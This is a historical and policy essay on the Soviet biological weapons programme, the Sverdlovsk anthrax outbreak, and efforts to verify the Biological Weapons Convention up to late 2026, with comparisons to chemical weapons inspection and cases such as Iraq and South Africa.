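At briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told many people in the programme that the United States was cheating too. Every scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about this had attended such briefings. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the Convention, and officers told them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists recalled that the briefers never produced any evidence. It is hard to tell how many listeners believed the claim.

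Soviet officials could have checked part of the story. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to a former American weapons centre that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets suspected that the work had moved to universities and companies, which a visit to an army base could not have disproved. The Soviet Union was about to do roughly the same thing with its own weapons work.

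But American intelligence had also planted the idea. Leitenberg's slides give an outline of the operation:

- In 1964 the FBI and the US Army began feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical weapons, in what they called Operation Shocker. Some of the documents dealt with botulinum toxin.
- American handlers used other channels to mislead Moscow about which biological agents they had chosen. One was Dmitri Polyakov, an officer of Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the United States.
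- After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they added the claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme.
- In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation to a group at the State Department. One of those present alerted the National Security Council, and the operation stopped. It is still unclear whether anyone sent Moscow a correction.

*Polyakov's Run* (2000), by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, drew wider attention to the matter by asking whether American intelligence's deception had backfired. The timing makes the idea harder to dismiss, because the lie about a secret programme circulated in the months when the Soviet leadership was deciding on its own. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*), and they think it may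 have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), their book also says that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so.

The evidence against a large effect is mostly the absence of references to the operation. Leitenberg found none in the Politburo papers he could obtain, in any retelling of the scientists' memorandum, or in accounts of the Central Committee's decision, and no one he interviewed had heard of it. This is not conclusive, because intelligence services rarely reveal their sources to the scientists they brief, and most of the relevant files are closed.

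Soviet officials also had older reasons to worry. Garthoff found a reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of an extensive American programme and ordered Soviet preparations. That evidence was largely correct at the time. Officials who had read for years about a real American programme would have needed little encouragement to doubt that it had closed.

Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen enough raw reporting to know that the United States had stopped. If so, the deception more likely helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov win an argument than started it. The operation was still a very bad idea, because the United States was asking other countries to trust an unverifiable ban while telling the most important of them, the Soviet Union, through channels the Soviets trusted, that the United States was breaking its word.

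### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. Until then, American intelligence had understood the Soviet programme very poorly. In Leitenberg's judgement, its reports since 1945 had covered little beyond Soviet capabilities. It first heard of the outbreak through rumours. Paperless Archives, which sells copies of declassified files, lists a CIA report of 15 October 1979 about an accident with 40 to 60 deaths. The Western press reported the outbreak early in 1980.

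By March 1980, American agencies had rejected badly run vaccine work as an explanation for the deaths, according to an assessment that now appears in the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*. All but one of the agencies on the committee saw "a high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active programme at Sverdlovsk. The exception, the State Department, agreed that stocks of a biological weapon had been involved but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

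Eight years after the treaty was signed, and five after it came into force, the United States suspected a violation at one military institute. Leitenberg says US assessments improved a good deal during the 1980s, but the full size of the civilian network remained hidden for most of the decade.

The Soviet Union blamed infected livestock. In 1980 Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported an anthrax outbreak among animals south of the city and said that people had fallen ill after eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals. This explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep and cows had died that April. The authorities had also acted as if it were true, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and burning any they found at road checkpoints.

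In April 1988 Soviet doctors went to the United States and presented their explanation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel 1988), a memorandum by an American intelligence officer, records a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences and plans for repeat sessions at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. The doctors reported 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases, 96 in all, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Several American scientists who attended, including Matthew Meselson, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

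They had some reason to doubt Washington's account. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of using fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Asia, and that charge had been discredited, partly by inquiries in which Meselson took part. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, thinks this episode deepened his doubts about the anthrax claim. Basic facts were also missing. Estimates of the dead ranged from about 60 to nearly 1,000, and estimates of the amount of anthrax from under a gram to kilograms. Time's *New report on germ research* said only that hundreds had died. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, so outsiders could not go there to count the dead.

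### How Meselson's team traced the source

Meselson got permission to investigate on site only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and his team visited in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital and public health records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from the remaining evidence.

The researchers had a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with survivors or their families. The team copied names and dates from gravestones in the part of the cemetery reserved for the victims. Local pathologists had kept their notes from 42 autopsies. The researchers used these sources to compile data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

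The team then mapped where 66 patients, including some who survived, would have spent the daytime in the first week of April, based on where they lived and worked. Fifty-seven of them would have been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from a military microbiology institute called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived there.

The team worked out the date of the release from a few apparent exceptions. Nine patients lived and worked outside the southern part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32, a base inside the strip. One man's diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the earliest recorded illness began on 4 April. In that interval, the wind at the nearby airport blew along the strip only on 2 April. During the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer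 than 2 per cent of readings.

Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line as it continued into the countryside, the farthest about 50 kilometres from the institute. Infected meat is unlikely to have reached customers only along a straight line downwind of a military laboratory.

A single release could explain the outbreak even though people kept falling ill for almost six weeks and older estimates gave anthrax an incubation of two to six days. The researchers cited experiments on monkeys in which inhaled spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. They also calculated that the escape could have been tiny, between a few milligrams and almost a gram.

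Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that this was "definitive proof", and he was right about the source of the outbreak. The study refuted the claim that tainted meat was to blame, but it could not show what the institute had been doing that day or what went wrong. Officials there told Russian newspapers that they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no escape. That answer was hard to disprove under a treaty that permits or bans work according to its purpose.

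Alibek's explanation for the leak, retold in The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, is that a technician took out a clogged filter and left a note that it needed replacing, but the next shift did not replace it. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that Alibek pieced this together from what colleagues said. His date of 30 March also doesn't match Meselson's. Even so, the filter story may well be right in substance.

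The accident led the programme to move production. Zilinskas writes that the military closed the Sverdlovsk production plant soon afterwards and moved its work to a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk. This shifted production from a site that Western intelligence was watching to one with a civilian label.

### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and spent months telling British and American officials what he knew. He was the first senior insider to tell the West about Biopreparat. Leitenberg dates the defection to October. Zilinskas's 2016 paper gives March, but October fits better with the diplomatic protest that followed in the spring.

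By then the Soviet Union had been in breach for about fourteen and a half years since the Convention came into force, or seventeen and a half since it was signed. Leitenberg counts eighteen years of successful cheating. These figures leave out the older programme, which the Soviet Union could legally keep until 1975 and which the West had also failed to understand.

On 15 May 1990, before the matter became public, Britain and the United States protested to Moscow and said they would rather settle it quietly. The arms industry's supervisors and Biopreparat drafted the reply, a denial, and Alibek had to take it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, the deputy minister who received him, said he knew who Alibek was and that "none of what is written here is true".

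Internal papers that Hoffman (2010) published in translation show the Soviet leadership debating how to maintain the cover-up. Gorbachev told Western leaders that he did not know about the programme but would find out, and later that his country had no biological weapons. He had a three-page summary of the programme from Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the arms industry. The summary itself contained some false information, along with the familiar claim that the Americans were doing the same.

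Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in Soviet missiles, tanks and aircraft, so his failure to end this programme is puzzling. Leitenberg's best explanation is that Gorbachev was in a weak position. By the time of the protests, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe was gone, the Baltic republics were leaving, and he had begun to rely on the army and the KGB, which were also his main sources of information about the programme.

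Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. Early in 1992, under American pressure, he publicly disclosed the programme and privately told British and American leaders that the Soviets had lied. On 11 April he ordered an end to the programme. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying of Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". A joint statement with Britain and the United States in September acknowledged the violation and promised visits to the military sites, but Russia later obstructed those visits.

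Alibek left for the United States that autumn, after the admission, so he added detail to what had already been admitted. Pasechnik had known one institute well, but Alibek had managed a large share of the programme and could describe how its parts fitted together.

Yeltsin's admission did not last as official policy. Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom he had put in charge of dismantling the programme, soon said he doubted that the anthrax had come from the military institute. Yeltsin complained that his deputies were stonewalling him. After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia returned to the position that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

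### How the programme stayed hidden

Biopreparat had a cover story for each kind of person who might ask, and the KGB called these stories legends. The University of Maryland slides distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- Local people and most outsiders heard that an institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of the work really was civilian, which made the story easy to support.
- Many employees heard a second version, that the institute secretly worked on defence against biological attack.
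- A small group with a special clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Koltsovo about 30 people out of 4,200 belonged to it.

The numbers at Koltsovo may help explain how such a large organisation kept its secret, since the great majority of its staff had nothing definite to betray. Domaradskij thought this account was too generous to them, and remarked that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could fail to understand what the work was for. The two views may both be true, because a technician could guess the purpose of his laboratory and still have no document or order that would persuade a foreign government. Estimates of the chance of a leak should probably be based on how many people could prove what a programme was doing, rather than on its total headcount.

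The civilian label protected Biopreparat partly because the Soviet Union had a large, genuine civilian industry for it to hide in. Soviet factories already grew microbes in bulk for medicines and dietary supplements. In 1974 a second decree promoted biotechnology across medicine, farming and industry, so new funding and buildings for biology needed little explanation. A foreign analyst who saw large fermenters in photographs of a plant would have seen equipment that the Convention allows.

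Compartments also kept the truth from people in the Soviet government. By 1990, according to Leitenberg, only four men knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had to find information for himself before he could discuss the matter with his American counterpart. Even the summary Gorbachev read was misleading in places. An unverified ban therefore needed more than honest leaders, because a leader might not have known that his own army was breaking it, and would have had trouble stopping the violations if he had known.

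The defensive label was the hardest to challenge, because the Convention permits defensive work and Soviet institutes did plenty of it. The same scientists who prepared anthrax as a weapon had developed a livestock vaccine against it that saved many thousands of animals. In the late 1980s, parties to the Convention began exchanging yearly reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and defence programmes, known as confidence-building measures. The Soviet Union reported only a defensive programme. No one had the right to check these reports, and there was no penalty for a false one.

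Accidents are an unreliable way to discover a secret weapons programme. In the early 1970s, smallpox virus escaped during an open-air test at the Aral Sea site and infected a scientist on a research ship. She carried it home to the port of Aralsk, where it infected others and killed several of them. This leak of a contagious weapon into a Soviet town did not expose the programme. Rumours did spread from Sverdlovsk, because it was a big city and many people died, but thirteen years passed before foreign scientists could examine the evidence there.

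The Soviet leadership did worry about inspections under a different treaty, the planned ban on chemical weapons. By November 1986 negotiators were close to agreeing on these inspections, and foreign visitors might soon have the right to enter Soviet plants. The Politburo therefore discussed the biological programme that month and set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs. The military won one extension after another, and the advanced research never stopped. Still, between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union did remove the filling machines and destroy its stocks. The prospect of inspectors seems to have achieved more than fourteen years of the Convention had.

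*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the Convention failed to detect the violation and that defectors exposed it. The paper's comparison with Iran gives reason to doubt that inspectors would have caught Biopreparat early. Iran's nuclear activities were subject to international inspection, yet an exiled opposition group revealed the secret part of its programme in 2002. Inspectors then went into Iran and reported what they found, whereas Britain and the United States had no right to visit the places that the defector Pasechnik described.

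## What could other states do once they suspected cheating?

Other states could ask questions and make accusations but could not force an answer. Since 1980, governments have tried private protests, exchange visits, a draft treaty on inspections, yearly reports and a complaint to the Security Council. None of the Convention's own procedures has established that a party broke it. The Soviet violation is not seriously disputed, mainly because defectors described it and Yeltsin admitted it.

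### Protest and consultation

In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten infected meat, and would not discuss the matter further. The parties then ended the conference with a final declaration in which they did not accuse anyone.

The United States did not take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. It also had few penalties left to threaten. President Carter had already cut grain sales and asked the Senate to delay a nuclear arms treaty because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

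The parties made the duty to consult more definite. In 1980 they agreed that any party could ask for a meeting of experts open to all members, and in 1986 that such a meeting should follow promptly. The first was held in 1997, after Cuba accused an American aircraft of spreading a crop pest. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to another plane. The British diplomat who chaired the meeting reported that no definite conclusion was possible because the subject was too technically complex and too much time had passed.

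### The Trilateral Process

Britain and the United States learned more by asking to inspect Soviet facilities. After they protested in May 1990, the Soviet Union let a joint team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The hosts answered some questions evasively, and the team left more suspicious but without proof of cheating.

Yeltsin's admission made a better arrangement possible. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on what became known as the Trilateral Process. British and American teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, within limits that protected commercial secrets. Russian teams would then have the same right in Britain and the United States. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had written rules for them.

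They never agreed on those rules. Teams visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and the Russians used part of their return visits to inspect the drug company Pfizer, which hurt the process's reputation with American industry. Russia wanted access to Western military sites equal to any access it gave, and the talks had lapsed by 1996. The military institutes at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) remained closed to foreign inspectors.

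The officers who had run the programme still controlled those institutes, and Yeltsin needed the army's support. Western governments needed Yeltsin too, especially to secure the nuclear weapons scattered across the former Soviet republics, so they had reason not to press him. Russia had also given only a sketchy account of its past programme, so even a team that was let in would have struggled to say what was missing.

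American funding achieved more than the agreement did, at least outside the military. The US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant in newly independent Kazakhstan. It and related schemes also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, which brought Western colleagues into several of Biopreparat's old institutes. From 2005 the US programme helped Ukraine secure and modernise its laboratories, and Russia later based its own accusation on that work.

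### The experts and the failed protocol

Other parties wanted a remedy that did not depend on the goodwill of three governments. The 1991 review conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. In 1992 and 1993, VEREX examined 21 possible measures, from satellite photographs and surveys of scientific papers to interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring inside a plant.

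The experts found that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work, but they thought some combinations could raise confidence that a state was complying. For example, if a government has to declare what a plant makes, a visitor can compare the declaration with the equipment, the production records and what the staff say, so a cheating state has to keep all of these consistent.

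VEREX could only study the problem. A special conference in 1994 created a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and it began substantive work in 1995. In the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text of some 200 pages. Its main provisions were:

- States would declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants.
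- A new international organisation would send small teams to declared sites, choosing some of them at random.
- A state with doubts about another's declaration could seek clarification.
- The organisation could investigate a suspected attack or a suspicious facility.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats, because a government could hide weapons work inside legitimate biology. He also said inspections would put companies' trade secrets at risk and could expose American defensive research to countries planning an attack. Critics of the protocol added that a clean inspection report might make a cheating government look innocent.

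Supporters, including Britain and the other members of the European Union, answered that the protocol would be useful even if it did not catch every cheat, because it would make cheating harder and riskier. On trade secrets, they pointed out that the draft let a host limit what visitors saw, and that inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty already worked in private plants. Some complained that American negotiators had insisted on weaker visits and then rejected the protocol for being weak.

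These answers conflict, because a host allowed to cover equipment to protect a drug company's secrets could also cover it to hide a weapon. The American objection is strongest for a small laboratory, which could do forbidden research with ordinary equipment and clean up in a few hours. It is weaker for a network like Biopreparat, whose production plants were enormous and whose hosts struggled with just a few days of questions in 1991. The protocol would probably have missed some small programmes, but it would have made a second Biopreparat much harder to run.

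There was reason to worry about defensive research. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet-style germ bomblet, and a small plant made from commercially available equipment, to learn what an enemy could do. Officials said this was legal defensive work, but the United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly reports to the convention's other parties, and it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

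The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. The other members could have opened a protocol among themselves, but it would have left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Several of them also had unresolved objections, notably over export controls. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year. When they reconvened, they agreed only to annual discussions with no power to negotiate.

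### The yearly reports

Confidence-building measures, the yearly reports that the parties agreed on in 1986, have outlasted all of these efforts. Governments now also report on vaccine plants, relevant laws and any past weapons work, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

More states have been filing their annual reports. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings, counted 106 reports in 2023, the first year with more than a hundred, and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had filed that year's report, and the Support Unit expected a new record. The other 81 of the 189 parties had still not filed, five months after the deadline.

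The reports' quality is harder to judge than their number. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists problems that have limited their value, including doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many submissions. The Support Unit, which collects and circulates the reports, has only four staff. An honest government can use a report to explain a new laboratory before its neighbours start to worry, but a dishonest one can use it to repeat a cover story, as the Soviet Union did.

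### Russia's complaint over Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It first invoked Article V, and the parties met in Geneva that September to hear the charge. Russia presented contracts, lists of pathogens and an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did public health work and that American help made them safer. The meeting ended without agreement on who was right.

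Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of its fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no state had held a veto. Some of the abstaining governments said they had seen no evidence that justified an inquiry.

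Russia's evidence was weak, but a more credible accuser would have faced some of the same difficulties. Public health laboratories have good reason to keep dangerous pathogens and study how they spread, and Article I permits both for peaceful purposes. Documents showing that a laboratory did this work are therefore little evidence of a violation.

Ukraine and the United States could not clear themselves either. They could publish papers and invite visitors, but there was no standing body whose inspectors could report their findings with any authority. The commission that Russia proposed would have included both the accuser and one of the accused. Russia quite possibly wanted the accusation more than an answer, because an unresolved charge is useful in wartime and the procedure required little effort from it.

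Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, repeated the charge on 9 April 2026, saying that the United States and NATO were breaking the Convention through more than 300 laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin, noted that he offered no documented evidence.

The United States makes its own accusations. According to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024), it assesses that Russia and North Korea maintain secret offensive programmes in violation of the Convention. The State Department's yearly compliance reports have also raised concerns, less definitely, about China and Iran. These reports rest largely on secret intelligence, so other governments mostly have to decide whether to trust the United States. Russia denies the charge, and the United States has not taken it to the Security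 Council, where Russia has a veto.

The UN Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use without going through the Security Council, much as Britain proposed in 1969. A UN team investigated in Syria in 2013 after nerve gas attacks there. This power does not cover secret development or production. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism's rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by Russian state media. The rules date from 1989 and a review could be sensible, but it would also give states that dislike such investigations a chance to narrow their scope.

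### The talks up to December 2026

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It created a working group on strengthening the Convention, open to all parties, with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block its report.

Russia has also used procedural objections to hold up other meetings. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting closed on the day it opened, after Russia raised the same objections as in the previous two years. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

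The United States returned to the subject in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the Convention. American officials held an event about it in Geneva that December, but CBW Events reported that many aspects were still unresolved. Malone's blog essay *The Invisible Inspectors* supports the idea and describes software that would look for signs of weapons work in published gene sequences, scientific papers, patents, and orders for DNA and equipment.

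Such a system might detect a programme that buys supplies openly or publishes too much. It would have more trouble detecting one in a state that keeps its suppliers and scientists under military control. A suspicious pattern would still usually have an innocent explanation, so somebody would have to visit the site to check, and the Convention gives nobody the right to do that.

The working group has not agreed on what kind of verification it wants. By February 2026 delegations were divided over whether all measures had to be legally binding or only some, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). At the August session the United States questioned the words "legally binding", while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Russia pressed for the yearly reports to cover military laboratories abroad, the subject of its complaints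 against the United States.

Delegations still made progress in the August session. By its end they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure somewhat overstates the progress, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and the hardest questions were still open, including how far future bodies must work by consensus and what powers the annual meeting should have. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions.

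If adopted, the draft report would create another working group to discuss possible verification measures, but it would not provide for inspections. It would also establish two bodies more substantial than the working group, one to advise on science and one to organise technical help for poorer countries.

The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting after it is to set dates for the next review conference. That conference is due in 2027, and the one after it is not expected until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice. The protocol could support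 investigations of alleged use, but it does not ban possession, so there would be no such ban to verify.

### What inspection added for chemical weapons

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has had most of what the biological treaty lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

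| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent body | Support unit of four people | OPCW, with its own inspectors |
| Declarations | Yearly reports that nobody checks | Stocks, weapons plants and many industrial sites |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared sites |
| Suspected secret site | Complaint to the Security Council, open to veto | Challenge inspection, unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it |
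| Collective decisions | By consensus | By vote if consensus fails |

OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of it in 2023. No comparable check exists for biological weapons. When Russia said that it had ended the Soviet programme, other governments could not verify what had happened at the military sites.

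Routine inspectors visit the places a government declares. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. An assassin needs so little nerve agent that inspectors could have checked every declared tonne correctly and still missed the supply used in the attack.

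The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, accuses Russia of using a Novichok agent against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and says Russia "highly likely" poisoned him with epibatidine in 2024. Epibatidine is a toxin, so the Biological Weapons Convention would also cover that case. The statement also accuses Russian forces of systematically using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents but forbids their use as a method of warfare.

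Inspection has been more useful for establishing facts after an attack. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent used in Salisbury. In November 2026 Britain told the OPCW's members that its staff had confirmed that a Ukrainian report on battlefield chemicals met their methodological standards, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Ukraine had no comparable body to turn to when Russia accused its laboratories of biological weapons work in 2022.

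Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members' ability to act by vote has mattered at least as much as their right to inspect. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that had been naming those behind chemical attacks in Syria. The following year the convention's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW name the attackers itself. It later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. These measures did not disarm President Assad, who kept part of his chemical weapons programme after promising to give it up. The OPCW gained fuller access only after he fell in December 2024, and Britain reported that 42 munitions were destroyed in August 2026.

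The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool against a hidden stockpile is the challenge inspection, which can take place at any site at short notice. No state had demanded one when Brown and Friedman wrote, and none appears to have done so since. The accusing state has to name the site, and if inspectors find nothing there, the result embarrasses the accuser and helps the accused. Britain has blamed Russia for Novichok attacks since 2018 but has never asked the OPCW to search a Russian laboratory for the nerve agent.

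## How well did the ban hold, and why did most states keep it?

Most states never tried to build biological weapons, before or after 1972, and there has been almost no open use since 1945. The ban held much less well among governments that wanted them. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes while party to the treaty, and Iraq built an arsenal after signing it but before ratifying it. Most other governments probably complied because they saw little use for the weapons, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed.

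### Counting the programmes

The most careful public count is in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* by Seth Carus (2017), who taught at the US National Defense University. Carus identified 23 countries that had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme. Three others considered one and decided against it, and he concluded that a further 18 never had one. By his count, the number of active programmes ranged from none in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990.

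A later estimate, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025), puts the peak higher and earlier, at ten programmes in the late 1970s. Both estimates place the peak after the Convention opened for signature in 1972, so the treaty did not immediately reduce the number of states pursuing biological weapons.

Cross and Carus write that most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. They add that only the United States and the Soviet Union developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. A simple count of programmes therefore gives a handful of scientists working for a security service the same weight as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

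The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang compiled a separate dataset, which Brown and Friedman used. It lists ten states that began pursuing biological weapons in the 1970s or 1980s: South Africa, Libya, Cuba, Bulgaria, the Soviet Union, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Laos and Vietnam. But it treats the Soviet Union as a newcomer, even though the Soviet programme dated from 1928, and it relied heavily on web pages, some of which have since disappeared.

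Only three of the ten, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, are well confirmed, meaning that the government admitted the programme or investigators later examined its records and staff. The list omits a fourth confirmed case, Rhodesia, whose white-minority government ran a small programme in the 1970s. No other state formally recognised that government, and it was never a party to the Convention.

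The evidence for the other seven is weaker. In 2004 American intelligence scaled back its claim about Cuba. Laos and Vietnam may be on the list because of the "yellow rain" accusations, which scientists discredited.

Intelligence agencies have reported biological weapons programmes that did not exist and missed others that did. In 2002 American agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active programme, but after the invasion investigators found that it did not. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, notes that real programmes were hard to discover because they were small, and that many came to light only after they had ended. Today's count of programmes could be too low for the same reason.

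Cross and Carus describe the current number of programmes as an all-time low. This is a slight overstatement, since Carus's earlier figure for 1920 was zero. But even if American suspicions about Russia, North Korea, Iran and China are all correct, the number is less than half the peak of the late 1970s.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the Convention on 11 May 1972 but did not ratify it until 19 June 1991, according to Stanford University Press' *Annotation for Germ Gambits*. Under international law, a signatory should not act to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But Iraq built its weapons before it took on the Convention's full obligations, so its arsenal is weaker evidence of a broken treaty than the Soviet one.

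The best account of Iraq's motives is by Amy Smithson, who interviewed dozens of UN inspectors and a few of the Iraqi scientists. She writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that an early Iraqi effort was faltering by the late 1970s. After Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor at Osirak in June 1981, Iraqi leaders turned to biological weapons as a strategic alternative. The programme restarted in 1983 and eventually employed about 500 people. Saddam Hussein believed that using gas against Iran had won him the war, and this encouraged him to expand the biological programme.

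After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq hurried to produce biological weapons. Just before the January 1991 deadline for its withdrawal, it filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax and two toxins. The coalition's bombing missed both the main production plant, Al Hakam, which Western intelligence had not identified, and the places where Iraq had hidden the filled weapons.

Iraq never used its biological weapons, though it may have come close. Saddam chose targets in Israel and Saudi Arabia. Smithson cites a CIA report that Iraq planned a conventional air raid followed by a second flight to spray a biological agent over Riyadh, but cancelled the second flight when the first was shot down.

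The Security Council required Iraq to join the Convention as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq ordered the weapons destroyed in May 1991, but it kept the Al Hakam plant and the staff, and claimed the plant made animal feed and pesticide. UN inspectors gathered enough evidence to force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and Al Hakam was demolished the following year. The inspectors had sweeping rights because Iraq had lost a war, and the Convention gives its parties no comparable rights over one another.

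### South Africa

South Africa is the clearer case of a violation. A chronology from Air University records that it joined the Geneva Protocol in 1963 and signed the Convention in 1972. It ratified the Convention in 1975, and in 1981 its armed forces began a secret chemical and biological programme called Project Coast.

*South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006) lists the South African programme's aims as new irritating and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for South African troops in Angola. The military doctor Wouter Basson drove the work. Gould says the programme ended in 1993, while *Verification and Transparency* (Rappert, Tandwa and Gould) gives 1995, both around the end of apartheid.

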